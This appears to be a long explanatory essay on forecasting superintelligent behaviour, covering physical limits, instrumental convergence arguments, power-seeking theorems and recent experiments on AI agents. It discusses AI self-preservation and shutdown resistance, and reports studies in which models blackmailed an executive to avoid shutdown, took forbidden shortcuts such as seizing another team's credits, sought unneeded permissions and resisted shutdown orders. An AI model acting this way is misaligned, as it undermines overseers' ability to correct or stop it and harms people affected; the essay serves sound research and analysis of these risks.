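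| Bekenstein bound | Quantum mechanics, relativity and the physics of black holes | A theory of quantum gravity that allows denser storage |
| Lloyd's estimate of memory | The known kinds of particles | Unknown particles, though 10,000 times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold |
| Size of a computer that cools from its surface | The melting point of materials, and engineering guesses about heat | Radiators, slower circuits or new forms of matter |
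| Years until growth stops | Sixty years of energy data | Any lasting change in the growth rate |

Estimates of how much energy is available are easier to overturn than the laws that govern it. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. He was right that the Sun could not create energy, but he did not know about nuclear fusion, which has kept it shining for about 4.6 billion years.

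New physics can also make limits stricter. Sandberg's review describes two proposals for how life could think forever. Freeman Dyson suggested thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled, and Frank Tipler suggested drawing on the energy of a collapsing universe. But astronomers had recently found evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, the universe will not collapse, and its temperature will stop falling before it reaches absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any civilization with finite resources could then erase only a finite number of bits.

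The forecast that exponential growth must end holds even if the estimated limits are inexact. If energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, a discovery that multiplied the available energy by ten would postpone the end by 116 years, and one that multiplied it by a million would postpone it by about 700. Energy use could keep growing at that rate indefinitely only if the supply also kept growing exponentially.

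## Goals that most capable agents would share

A forecaster may know how much energy a superintelligence could capture, but whether it would try depends on its goals, and nobody knows what those would be. Several researchers have argued that part of its behaviour is predictable anyway, because the same few means would help with almost any goal.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes the Deep Blue example to any domain too complicated for perfect play. In such a domain, a less intelligent agent can predict who will win, but it cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves. If it could, it would play equally well by making those moves itself.

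In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so his best guess at the next move would be the same for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction that the game will end in a win for Kasparov, based on knowing what Kasparov is trying to do and how good he is at it.

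A reader of the essay compared this to a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather, but the room will stay at about 20 degrees. Kasparov and the thermostat both produce predictable results because they adjust to changing circumstances.

The argument fails where an agent has no chance to correct its course. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks the ball bounces off. No player, however intelligent, could release the ball so that it hit a chosen disk much later, though a player who could nudge the ball along the way might manage it. The argument is also little help when two equally strong players meet, or when nobody knows what a player wants. For example, someone who didn't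 know that Kasparov was letting a child win would wrongly predict that Kasparov would win.

### Doing without the goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, as Bostrom's track hypothesis assumed, forecasters can start from that goal. If it inherited its motives from a human brain, as Hanson's ems do, they can start from human motives. Or they can ask which instrumental goals, those an agent pursues because they help with something else, would serve nearly any final goal.

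Forecasting from convergent goals doesn't require knowledge of the particular agent. Bostrom thinks forecasters may need this method because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

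The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He summarised the steps in a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A robot that can rewrite its own software benefits from any improvement for as long as it runs, but an accidental change to its goals does lasting damage, so it has reason to study its own design and write its goals down explicitly.

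The robot also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, this person can spend $300 travelling through all three cities and end up where they started. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids all such losses only if it acts as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come to behave this way, and would then protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources.

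Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, doubt that the theorem would push agents so far. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An agent unsure of its values might also think it dangerous to become a utility maximiser, because it could permanently lose anything it left out of its utility function. Besides, any series of decisions maximises some utility function, so calling an agent a maximiser predicts nothing until someone specifies what kind of function it has.

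These objections apply less to Bostrom's version because it only assumes that agents are good at finding means to their ends. He accepts that an agent with inconsistent beliefs may lose little if it never meets a clever bookmaker.

### Two agents with opposite goals

The Earth has roughly 40 million square kilometres of forest. Suppose a planter is an AI agent whose only goal is to have as much forest as possible in 100 years, and a clearer is one whose only goal is to have as little as possible. The table gives invented figures for the forest left after 100 years, in millions of square kilometres, if people build only one of these agents.

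| What the operators do | Forest if they built the planter | Forest if they built the clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the agent down at once | 40 | 40 |
| Leave it running with its goal unchanged | 60 | 20 |
| Reverse its goal | 20 | 60 |

**Survival.** Each agent has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence, because by its own standard the outcome is 20 million square kilometres better if it isn't shut down. Cutting the chance of immediate shutdown from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would therefore be worth a million square kilometres to either agent.

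This reason disappears if something else would do the job as well. If the operators planned to replace the planter with a better one, letting them would serve its goal. An agent whose goal ended tonight would have no reason to be running tomorrow. And an agent that wanted the forest to end up just as it would have without the agent's interference might do best by shutting down at once.

**Unchanged goals.** Judging by its present goal, the planter would prefer shutdown to having that goal reversed, because shutdown would leave 40 million square kilometres of forest and reversal would leave 20 million. The clearer would also prefer shutdown. This fits Bostrom's view that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can copy itself.

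But either agent would accept a milder goal if the alternative was shutdown. The planter would gain from a new goal that led to 50 million square kilometres, and the clearer from one that led to 30 million. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a criminal system that agrees to "rehabilitation" to avoid prison. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would deal with it, or delete a part of its goals that took more resources to store than it was likely to be worth. Some agents might also have final goals about what their own goals should be.

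**Better thinking.** Both agents would benefit from understanding soil, rainfall and politics. Suppose a year of study would make either of them work 10 per cent faster from then on. If the agent had a century, the remaining 99 years would produce as much as about 109 years of work at the old speed. If it had only five years, the remaining four would produce 4.4 years' worth, so it would do better not to study. Studying increases the total work done only if the agent has more than 11 years.

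Learning may also be worthless to an agent that has reliable advisers. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* points out that an agent could even have the final goal of being unintelligent.

**Better technology.** Cheap drones would suit both agents, since a drone can drop seeds or spray herbicide. Better chainsaws would help only the clearer, and the planter might try to stop anyone from inventing them. Bostrom similarly notes that handloom weavers may have had good reason to oppose mechanical looms, even though the looms were more efficient. The forecast therefore works best for technologies with many uses. Even then, an agent may not use a technology enough to justify developing it. It may also care about the method, for example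 if it wants forests that people planted by hand. A singleton might also avoid useful technology that could help rebels.

Two agents with exactly opposed final goals for a forest would both benefit from more resources, such as land, energy and computers. If people built both agents, wanting the same resources would make them rivals, and their opposed goals would prevent any compromise over the forest. Omohundro expects agents to get resources from others by whatever means work, including trade, theft and murder, unless their goals give them reason not to.

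People need only so much food and shelter, and they often gather more for status. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to gather more than a modest amount of resources even if it had nobody to impress, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including defences and backup copies. Even if it cared about only one small region, it could use resources from elsewhere, including space, to protect that region.

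An agent with an easily satisfied goal may still have an incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to check its count again and again. It would do so only if it placed almost no value on the resources each check used. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 per cent and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The first three checks reduce it by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points. If the agent values the resources for a check as much as a reduction of 0.05 points, it stops after two. An agent whose goal was to use as few resources as possible might not check at all.

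### From useful to pursued

An agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help achieve one of its goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes the argument by saying that if your goal is to play good chess and having more resources helps, you "should try to get more resources". That is good advice for an agent with one goal, but an agent with several goals might have others that outweigh it.

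Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Some means would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence as the claim that attaining some instrumental values would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects to this inference. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

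Armstrong and his co-authors also use people as counterexamples, since many turn down powerful careers and some avoid learning. A reader replied that the theory predicts people will give up a means to enjoy an end, and that spending one's savings on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that money was useless. This defends the first claim but not the second, because how often agents give up resources for something else depends on their final goals, which the thesis was supposed to let forecasters ignore.

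Omohundro could also answer that his "drives" are only tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, as Thorstad's scruples do. The planter and the clearer have no such scruples because their goals concern only forest. The dispute is then about how many powerful agents would resemble them.

Thorstad considers a common argument that many AI systems would have goals that threaten humanity. According to this argument, developers cannot state human values precisely, so they train systems on imperfect substitutes, and a system may learn a goal that stops matching the intended one in new situations. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but argues that their size matters. A system that cares slightly too much about people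 drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but is no threat to humanity. A catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about people losing power, or that values something else enough to outweigh it.

He adds that the clearest examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

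This is good evidence that developers no longer have to express every goal as a crude formula, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. An agent can describe human values accurately without sharing them, and a model loses nothing by refusing a request in conversation. A better test is how agents behave when breaking a rule would help them finish a task.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that values human welfare would not destroy humanity but might still try to control the few people able to override it. Suppose the agent adds up the welfare of 8 billion people equally, and 1,000 of them can override it. Even if controlling those 1,000 destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 8 million. Control would still increase total welfare if ending the risk of an override added more than that. Clark concludes that caring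 about people is not enough to make an agent respect their authority.

The calculation assumes that the agent is certain of its goal and sees no benefit in people correcting its mistakes. An agent that doubted its own judgement could prefer to leave the override in place, and one with a firm rule against manipulation would not make the calculation. Clark also accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its strength is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

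For some goals on the list, the thesis may not even predict whether agents will lean towards them or away from them. Clark reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options open. Gallow found no such bias towards survival, and would give no better than even odds that an agent's choices promote it. Clark replies that if a goal takes time to achieve, being shut down before then makes success less likely by definition. This is true of the planter, but an agent with random desires may not have a goal that takes time.

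### From pursued to pursued without limit

Most people want money, but very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing. But people also have less use for extreme wealth than some agents would. One person can hardly live in a thousand houses, while an agent with an open-ended goal could use a thousand times as much energy to run a thousand times as many copies of itself, all working on that goal.

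Such an agent would still stop acquiring resources when the effort of getting more outweighed the benefit. Rivals can make resources harder to get, and Bostrom warns that an agent that starts late may find everything already taken. He also says that nobody fully understands how the possibility of other superintelligences would change these incentives. His forecast of unlimited acquisition was meant to apply without knowing the agent's goal, but it is strongest for a singleton that has technology for acquiring resources easily, an open-ended goal and no other goals that restrain it.

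Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judge Omohundro's argument similarly. They consider it nearly certain that agents *could* develop these drives, but think further assumptions are needed to show that agents very likely *would*, such as that their goals are much simpler than human morality. They still find the argument useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers can ask how a particular system would differ from it.

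### A direction without means or dates

If the thesis holds for a particular agent, it predicts what the agent would try to get, but not how. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence might find methods that no human would think of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which means would help it, but its methods are harder to foresee. The thesis also doesn't predict when an agent would act, because the agent might wait years if waiting improved its chances.

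This makes the forecast hard to refute by watching an agent for a short time. The best evidence against it would be capable agents with long-term goals regularly passing up easy and safe ways to gain resources, when none of their other goals explained the choice.

If someone had built either the planter or the clearer, an observer who didn't know which could still predict that it would try to stay running, keep its goal, and acquire land and energy. But the observer couldn't predict whether the world would end up with more forest or less.

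## Mathematical results on power-seeking

The planter and the clearer would both want land and energy, but we can't infer from two invented agents what most agents would want. Several researchers have tried to prove a more general result by defining a set of possible goals and calculating the share for which an agent would do best by gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Critics mostly accept the proofs but question whether they apply to systems that people build and train.

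### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known results. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. The model consists of:

- states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- actions, which are the agent's choices in each state
- the probability that each action leads to each next state
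- rewards, which measure how much each state is worth to the agent.

A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible. A discount rate sets how much less the agent values later rewards.

A goal in this model is a reward function, a list of rewards with one for each state. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and shuffle the rewards among the states. They say "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every starting list, at least as many of its shuffles favour that action as favour the alternative.

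The theorem on keeping options open concerns an agent that must choose between two separate parts of its environment. The larger part contains a copy of the smaller one, plus at least one more option worth having. If an arrangement of rewards makes the smaller part better, swapping the rewards in that part with those in its copy makes the larger part better. Each arrangement that favours the smaller part is therefore paired with one that favours the larger, so at least as many arrangements favour the larger part as the smaller.

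Another theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends not to end up permanently in any particular state if it could stay in at least two others. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

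Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals. Optimal agents do not always go where they would have the most power. In one example, an agent can move to a position with access to three final outcomes, or to one with access to only two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the position with three outcomes has a power of 3/4 and the other has 2/3. But moving to the more powerful position is optimal only one time in three, because it is a detour unless the extra outcome has the highest reward.

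### An example with four outcomes

Suppose an agent must go left or right. Going left leads to outcome A, and going right leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. Each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all four rewards. It should go left only if A has the highest reward. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four.

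Shuffling the rewards gives the same answer. Any four different rewards can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A gets the highest reward in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18.

If the junction offered *n* outcomes instead of three, going right would be optimal with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), confirms that more options can strengthen the tendency. The earlier paper proved that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown in one small environment, and the follow-up raises that bound to three quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

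These calculations treat the outcomes as interchangeable. The table shows how the answer changes when the outcomes aren't interchangeable or when going right carries a penalty.

| Change to the example | Chance that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| No change | 75 per cent |
| B, C and D always have the same reward as one another | 50 per cent |
| A reward that comes one step later counts for 60 per cent as much, and A comes one step sooner than the others | 45 per cent |
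| A's reward can be anything from 0 to 2 | 38 per cent |
| Going right costs 0.5 | 27 per cent |
| The designers succeed in giving A the highest reward | 0 per cent |

Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real systems rarely behave optimally and usually see only part of their surroundings. The follow-up relaxes the requirement of optimality. According to Clark, it covers a broad class of decision-makers whose behaviour can be redirected by changing their objective. But it still counts possible objectives, so it does not show which one a particular agent has.

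### Random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses a different model of goals. The agent can care about anything, including how an outcome came about, so each complete history of the world has its own value. Gallow assumes an observer who knows nothing about these values. The observer expects the same value for every history, thinks a value above that expectation is as likely as one equally far below it, and learns nothing about one history's value from another's.

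Under these assumptions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. If an agent can only gather resources or not gather them, and no further choices follow, its desires are as likely to favour gathering as not gathering. With more acts to choose from, or with a series of decisions, Gallow found three biases.

An act that leaves more to chance is less likely to be the best one available, because averaging over many possible outcomes tends to give it a middling value. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's value is proportional to √(Σ*p*²), where the *p*s are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. The square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes.

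The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent each if the odds were equal. He also proves that in a one-off decision among *n* acts, each has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen. With three acts, the minimum is 25 per cent, so no act can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

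This bias gives little reason to expect power-seeking. It might even count against self-improvement, because an agent that improved its own thinking could not easily foresee what it would choose afterwards.

**Keeping the same desires.** Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first prize. It then compares the world where it has new desires and the first prize with the better of the two worlds where it keeps its desires. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two-thirds of the time.

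Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow's calculation assumes that the agent judges a change of desires by the desires it has before the change.

Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so if each plan is equally likely to be best, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent waits on the first day. This bias towards having more choices later agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow points out that it is not a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan starts with the safe option, so an agent with random desires would probably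 play Russian roulette.

Gallow concludes that there is no general bias towards gathering resources, but his even odds apply when the agent does nothing further with a resource after acquiring it, and agents usually acquire resources to do something else with them. Suppose an agent could reach ten outcomes without a factory and 90 different ones with it, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be its favourite. If building the factory costs nothing, the agent will build it nine times in ten. The forecast therefore depends on which outcomes a resource makes possible and which it rules out.

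Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. For the sake of argument, he assumes that a superintelligence would have desires and that they would be random, but he thinks it is fair to doubt both assumptions. Training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

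### Why power cannot always be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less than Gallow about how random goals arise. His random agent maximises the expected value of the final outcome. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and it is not indifferent between all outcomes. Its preferences about different outcomes can be related to one another. He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between more power and less:

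- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose more power.
- Absolute: it chooses more power with probability 1.

The kind of convergence depends on what "more power" means. If it means keeping every existing option and gaining a new one, convergence is strict but not absolute, because the agent may have no use for the new option. If it means having a larger set of options that contains only a relabelled version of the smaller set, with different outcomes, convergence is weak.

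Absolute convergence requires an option that improves an agent's prospects whatever it prefers. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes happen with 60 per cent probability, and the other two are equally likely if it fails. More computing power would raise this to 80 per cent. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would benefit, so it would choose the extra computing power and accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

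Real choices rarely work like this, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that for some positions, no ranking by power predicts what random agents choose. For example, in a world with four possible outcomes, an agent in the "shield" position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. An agent in the "boost" position can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the value of each position to two kinds of agent, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

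| Agent | Value of the shield | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the shield and the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, so predicting the choice requires knowing how common each kind is. An observer who has no idea which outcome an agent favours could still expect most agents to be easy to please, or expect most to be hard to please. This is a problem for any forecast made from ignorance, because different ways of being ignorant about goals lead to different forecasts.

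The ambiguity matters less if an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no position is worth more to it than absolute power, and near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

An agent might still decline to try for absolute power. Suppose both agents are in the boost position, and failure would bring the outcome they like least. The hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, but the easy-to-please agent should try only if its chance is above 83 per cent. In the shield position, the easy-to-please agent would already have everything it wanted, so it should never take the risk. An agent whose present position is worth only 0.1 should try if its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

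Tarsney's results are therefore most useful for predicting an agent that has a good chance of becoming a singleton and expects little if it doesn't try. He thinks they may be relatively uninformative about a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks.

Gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, some friends order a pizza together, and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Gaining power does mean, at least partly, taking it from others when agents want different things and will not give way, but Tarsney's theorems do not show how often that would happen.

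He also leaves open whether real AI systems would have anything like random goals. An agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, so no form of power would attract every agent. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should consider it equally likely to like or dislike power, in which case the weaker forms of convergence would still hold. That is reasonable for such an observer, but developers who trained a system to avoid seizing power would have some information about it.

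### Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

Thorstad examined what the theorems imply about the risk from AI in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and developed his criticism in 2026. He argues that catastrophe requires many agents to seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wanted to save whales could seek it.

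Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions make it optimal to go there. Developers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. That seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally and treat Dreamland much like shutdown. But then we can't use the number of states to predict what the agent will do.

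The same problem affects the four-outcome example. If A were split into 97 slightly different ways of being switched off, and each of the 100 outcomes had an independent random reward, going right would be optimal only 3 per cent of the time. If the agent valued all 97 equally, the figure would still be 75 per cent. Choosing which differences matter to the agent therefore requires an assumption about its goals.

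Thorstad's most important objection is that counting other goals an agent might have had reveals little about what it will do with the goal it has. He says he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Of the 24 ways to shuffle the values he places on these four acts, 18 make one of the crimes the best choice, the same three quarters as in the example with A, B, C and D. This does not mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing did not assign values to acts at random. He argues that training would not assign them at random either, for a superintelligence with some capacity for moral learning.

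This is a convincing criticism of the count, but it leaves open how reliably training produces the intended goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed part of that question in 2023. As Clark describes their work, they considered only goals consistent with an agent's training and argued that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assumed that training gives the agent one of these goals, and they did not test the argument experimentally.

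In the four-outcome example, suppose that A is shutdown and that training has reliably taught the agent to value it at 0.9. B, C and D never came up in training, so their values are still random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent avoids shutdown if it values at least one of them above 0.9, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. With 22 new outcomes instead of three, the probability is 90 per cent. Training that is adequate when the agent has few new alternatives could therefore fail when it has many.

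But this calculation assumes that nothing the agent learned affects how it values new outcomes. An agent that had learned to value human control in general would give a low value to any new outcome that reduced that control. The answer depends on whether training teaches broad values or only preferences about familiar cases. The theorems include no model of learning that could settle this.

Clark's reply to Gallow, about goals that take time, avoids having to choose a distribution over goals. But it assumes an agent that can compare every pair of outcomes, so developers could build agents that the argument doesn't cover. In a leading proposal for making agents accept shutdown, the philosopher Elliott Thornley would give them incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Turner, Gallow and Tarsney also represent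 goals with numbers that rank every outcome, so their results would not automatically cover such agents either.

### What forecast the theorems support

The theorems support the forecast that an agent will probably seek power in a given situation if it reliably chooses whatever best serves its goals, if those goals do not favour the outcomes it would lose by gaining power, and if gaining power would let it reach more outcomes it might want without giving up much. The forecast holds for a wider range of goals if the agent could bring about almost anything it wanted.

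To turn this into a probability for a real system, a forecaster must estimate how likely training is to leave the system's goals unconstrained in the relevant respect. Suppose the forecaster estimates 20 per cent, and thinks the system would otherwise certainly accept shutdown. If the system has 99 alternatives to shutdown, and unconstrained goals make each of the 100 outcomes equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it resists is 0.2 × 0.99, or 19.8 per cent. With 999,999 alternatives, the chance rises only to about 20 per cent. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate about training, which has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave.

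## What present AI agents show about shared goals

Omohundro and Bostrom published their arguments in 2008 and 2012, before anyone had built an AI agent that could use a computer to carry out a long series of tasks. Most such agents today are language models with access to tools such as a command line, so researchers can give them ordinary work and see whether they gather resources or avoid shutdown.

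### What would count as support

An agent that resists being switched off could have reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. To support instrumental convergence, the behaviour should appear in many kinds of task and in models from different developers, since otherwise it may be a quirk of one company's training. It should also help the agent do its task. If agents take extra money as often when it is useless as when they need it, they are not taking it as a means to anything.

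For a behavior to count as evidence of a shared goal, nobody should have told the agent to do it, even indirectly. If someone orders an agent to finish a job and then orders it to stop halfway, the instructions conflict, and the agent may resist stopping only because it guesses wrong about which one matters more.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines refusing to be switched off, as well as essays explaining why machines might refuse. A model in a situation that resembles such a story may be continuing the story.

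*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In one test, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers had removed the less harmful options. Anthropic later trained Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The principles may explain some of that drop, but if the stories also helped, other stories in the training data may have made the model more likely to blackmail people.

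### Shortcuts in office work

Less dramatic situations give better evidence. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentions. In one task, an agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In other tasks, the shortcut keeps a machine running past its scheduled shutdown.

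They ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, and software checked what each agent had done. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the main comparisons, with 210 runs in each row.

| Version of the tasks | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9 per cent |
| The same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 1.9 per cent |
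| The same, but the rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7 per cent |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1 per cent |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5 per cent |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6 per cent |

When the shortcut was permitted, agents took it 17 times in the version where it helped and once in the version where it did not, so they were mostly using it as a means to an end. The results also count against the idea that they were imitating science fiction. A model doing that should respond to drama, but calling the task critical made no difference, and adding language about existential stakes made almost none.

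The behaviour was not widespread, though. Two of Google's Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. Even when the official procedure was blocked, agents avoided the shortcut in more than four out of five runs. In one such run, GPT-5.5 reported the budget shortfall and left the task unfinished.

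Small changes also had large effects. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, blocking the official procedure led to shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem cut this to four. These agents seem to weigh finishing the task against following the rules, and they usually follow the rules. This is compatible with Omohundro's view that his drives are only tendencies, but it would be unexpected in an agent that cared only about its task.

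In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models from four developers administer a Linux server. Each model worked through a series of ten tasks 40 times, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge looked for agents that took resources or permissions they did not need, resisted termination or hid what they were doing. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The judge could recognise power-seeking, since it flagged every run in which the researchers had explicitly told a model to seek power.

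In some runs, the researchers warned agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. The judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks with this warning alone and 2 per cent without it, so the threat did not increase power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 did show a kind of self-preservation, but it did so by doing the assigned work better. It went back to repair earlier failures and said openly that it wanted to get above 70 per cent.

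Power-seeking was more common in harder tasks. Agents sought power in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of tasks that took five or fewer. This fits the finding about blocked procedures, but confusion could also explain some of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of any model, at 5.6 per cent, partly because it kept starting later tasks before anyone had asked it to.

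Azarm and colleagues also sent agents a genuine order to abandon their work. Opus 4.6 rejected the order 60 to 70 per cent of the time, saying that it came from an attacker. Without that explanation, the refusals might look like shutdown resistance.

### Shutdown and ambiguous instructions

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the best-known experiments on shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. The researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

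When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they added that a model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

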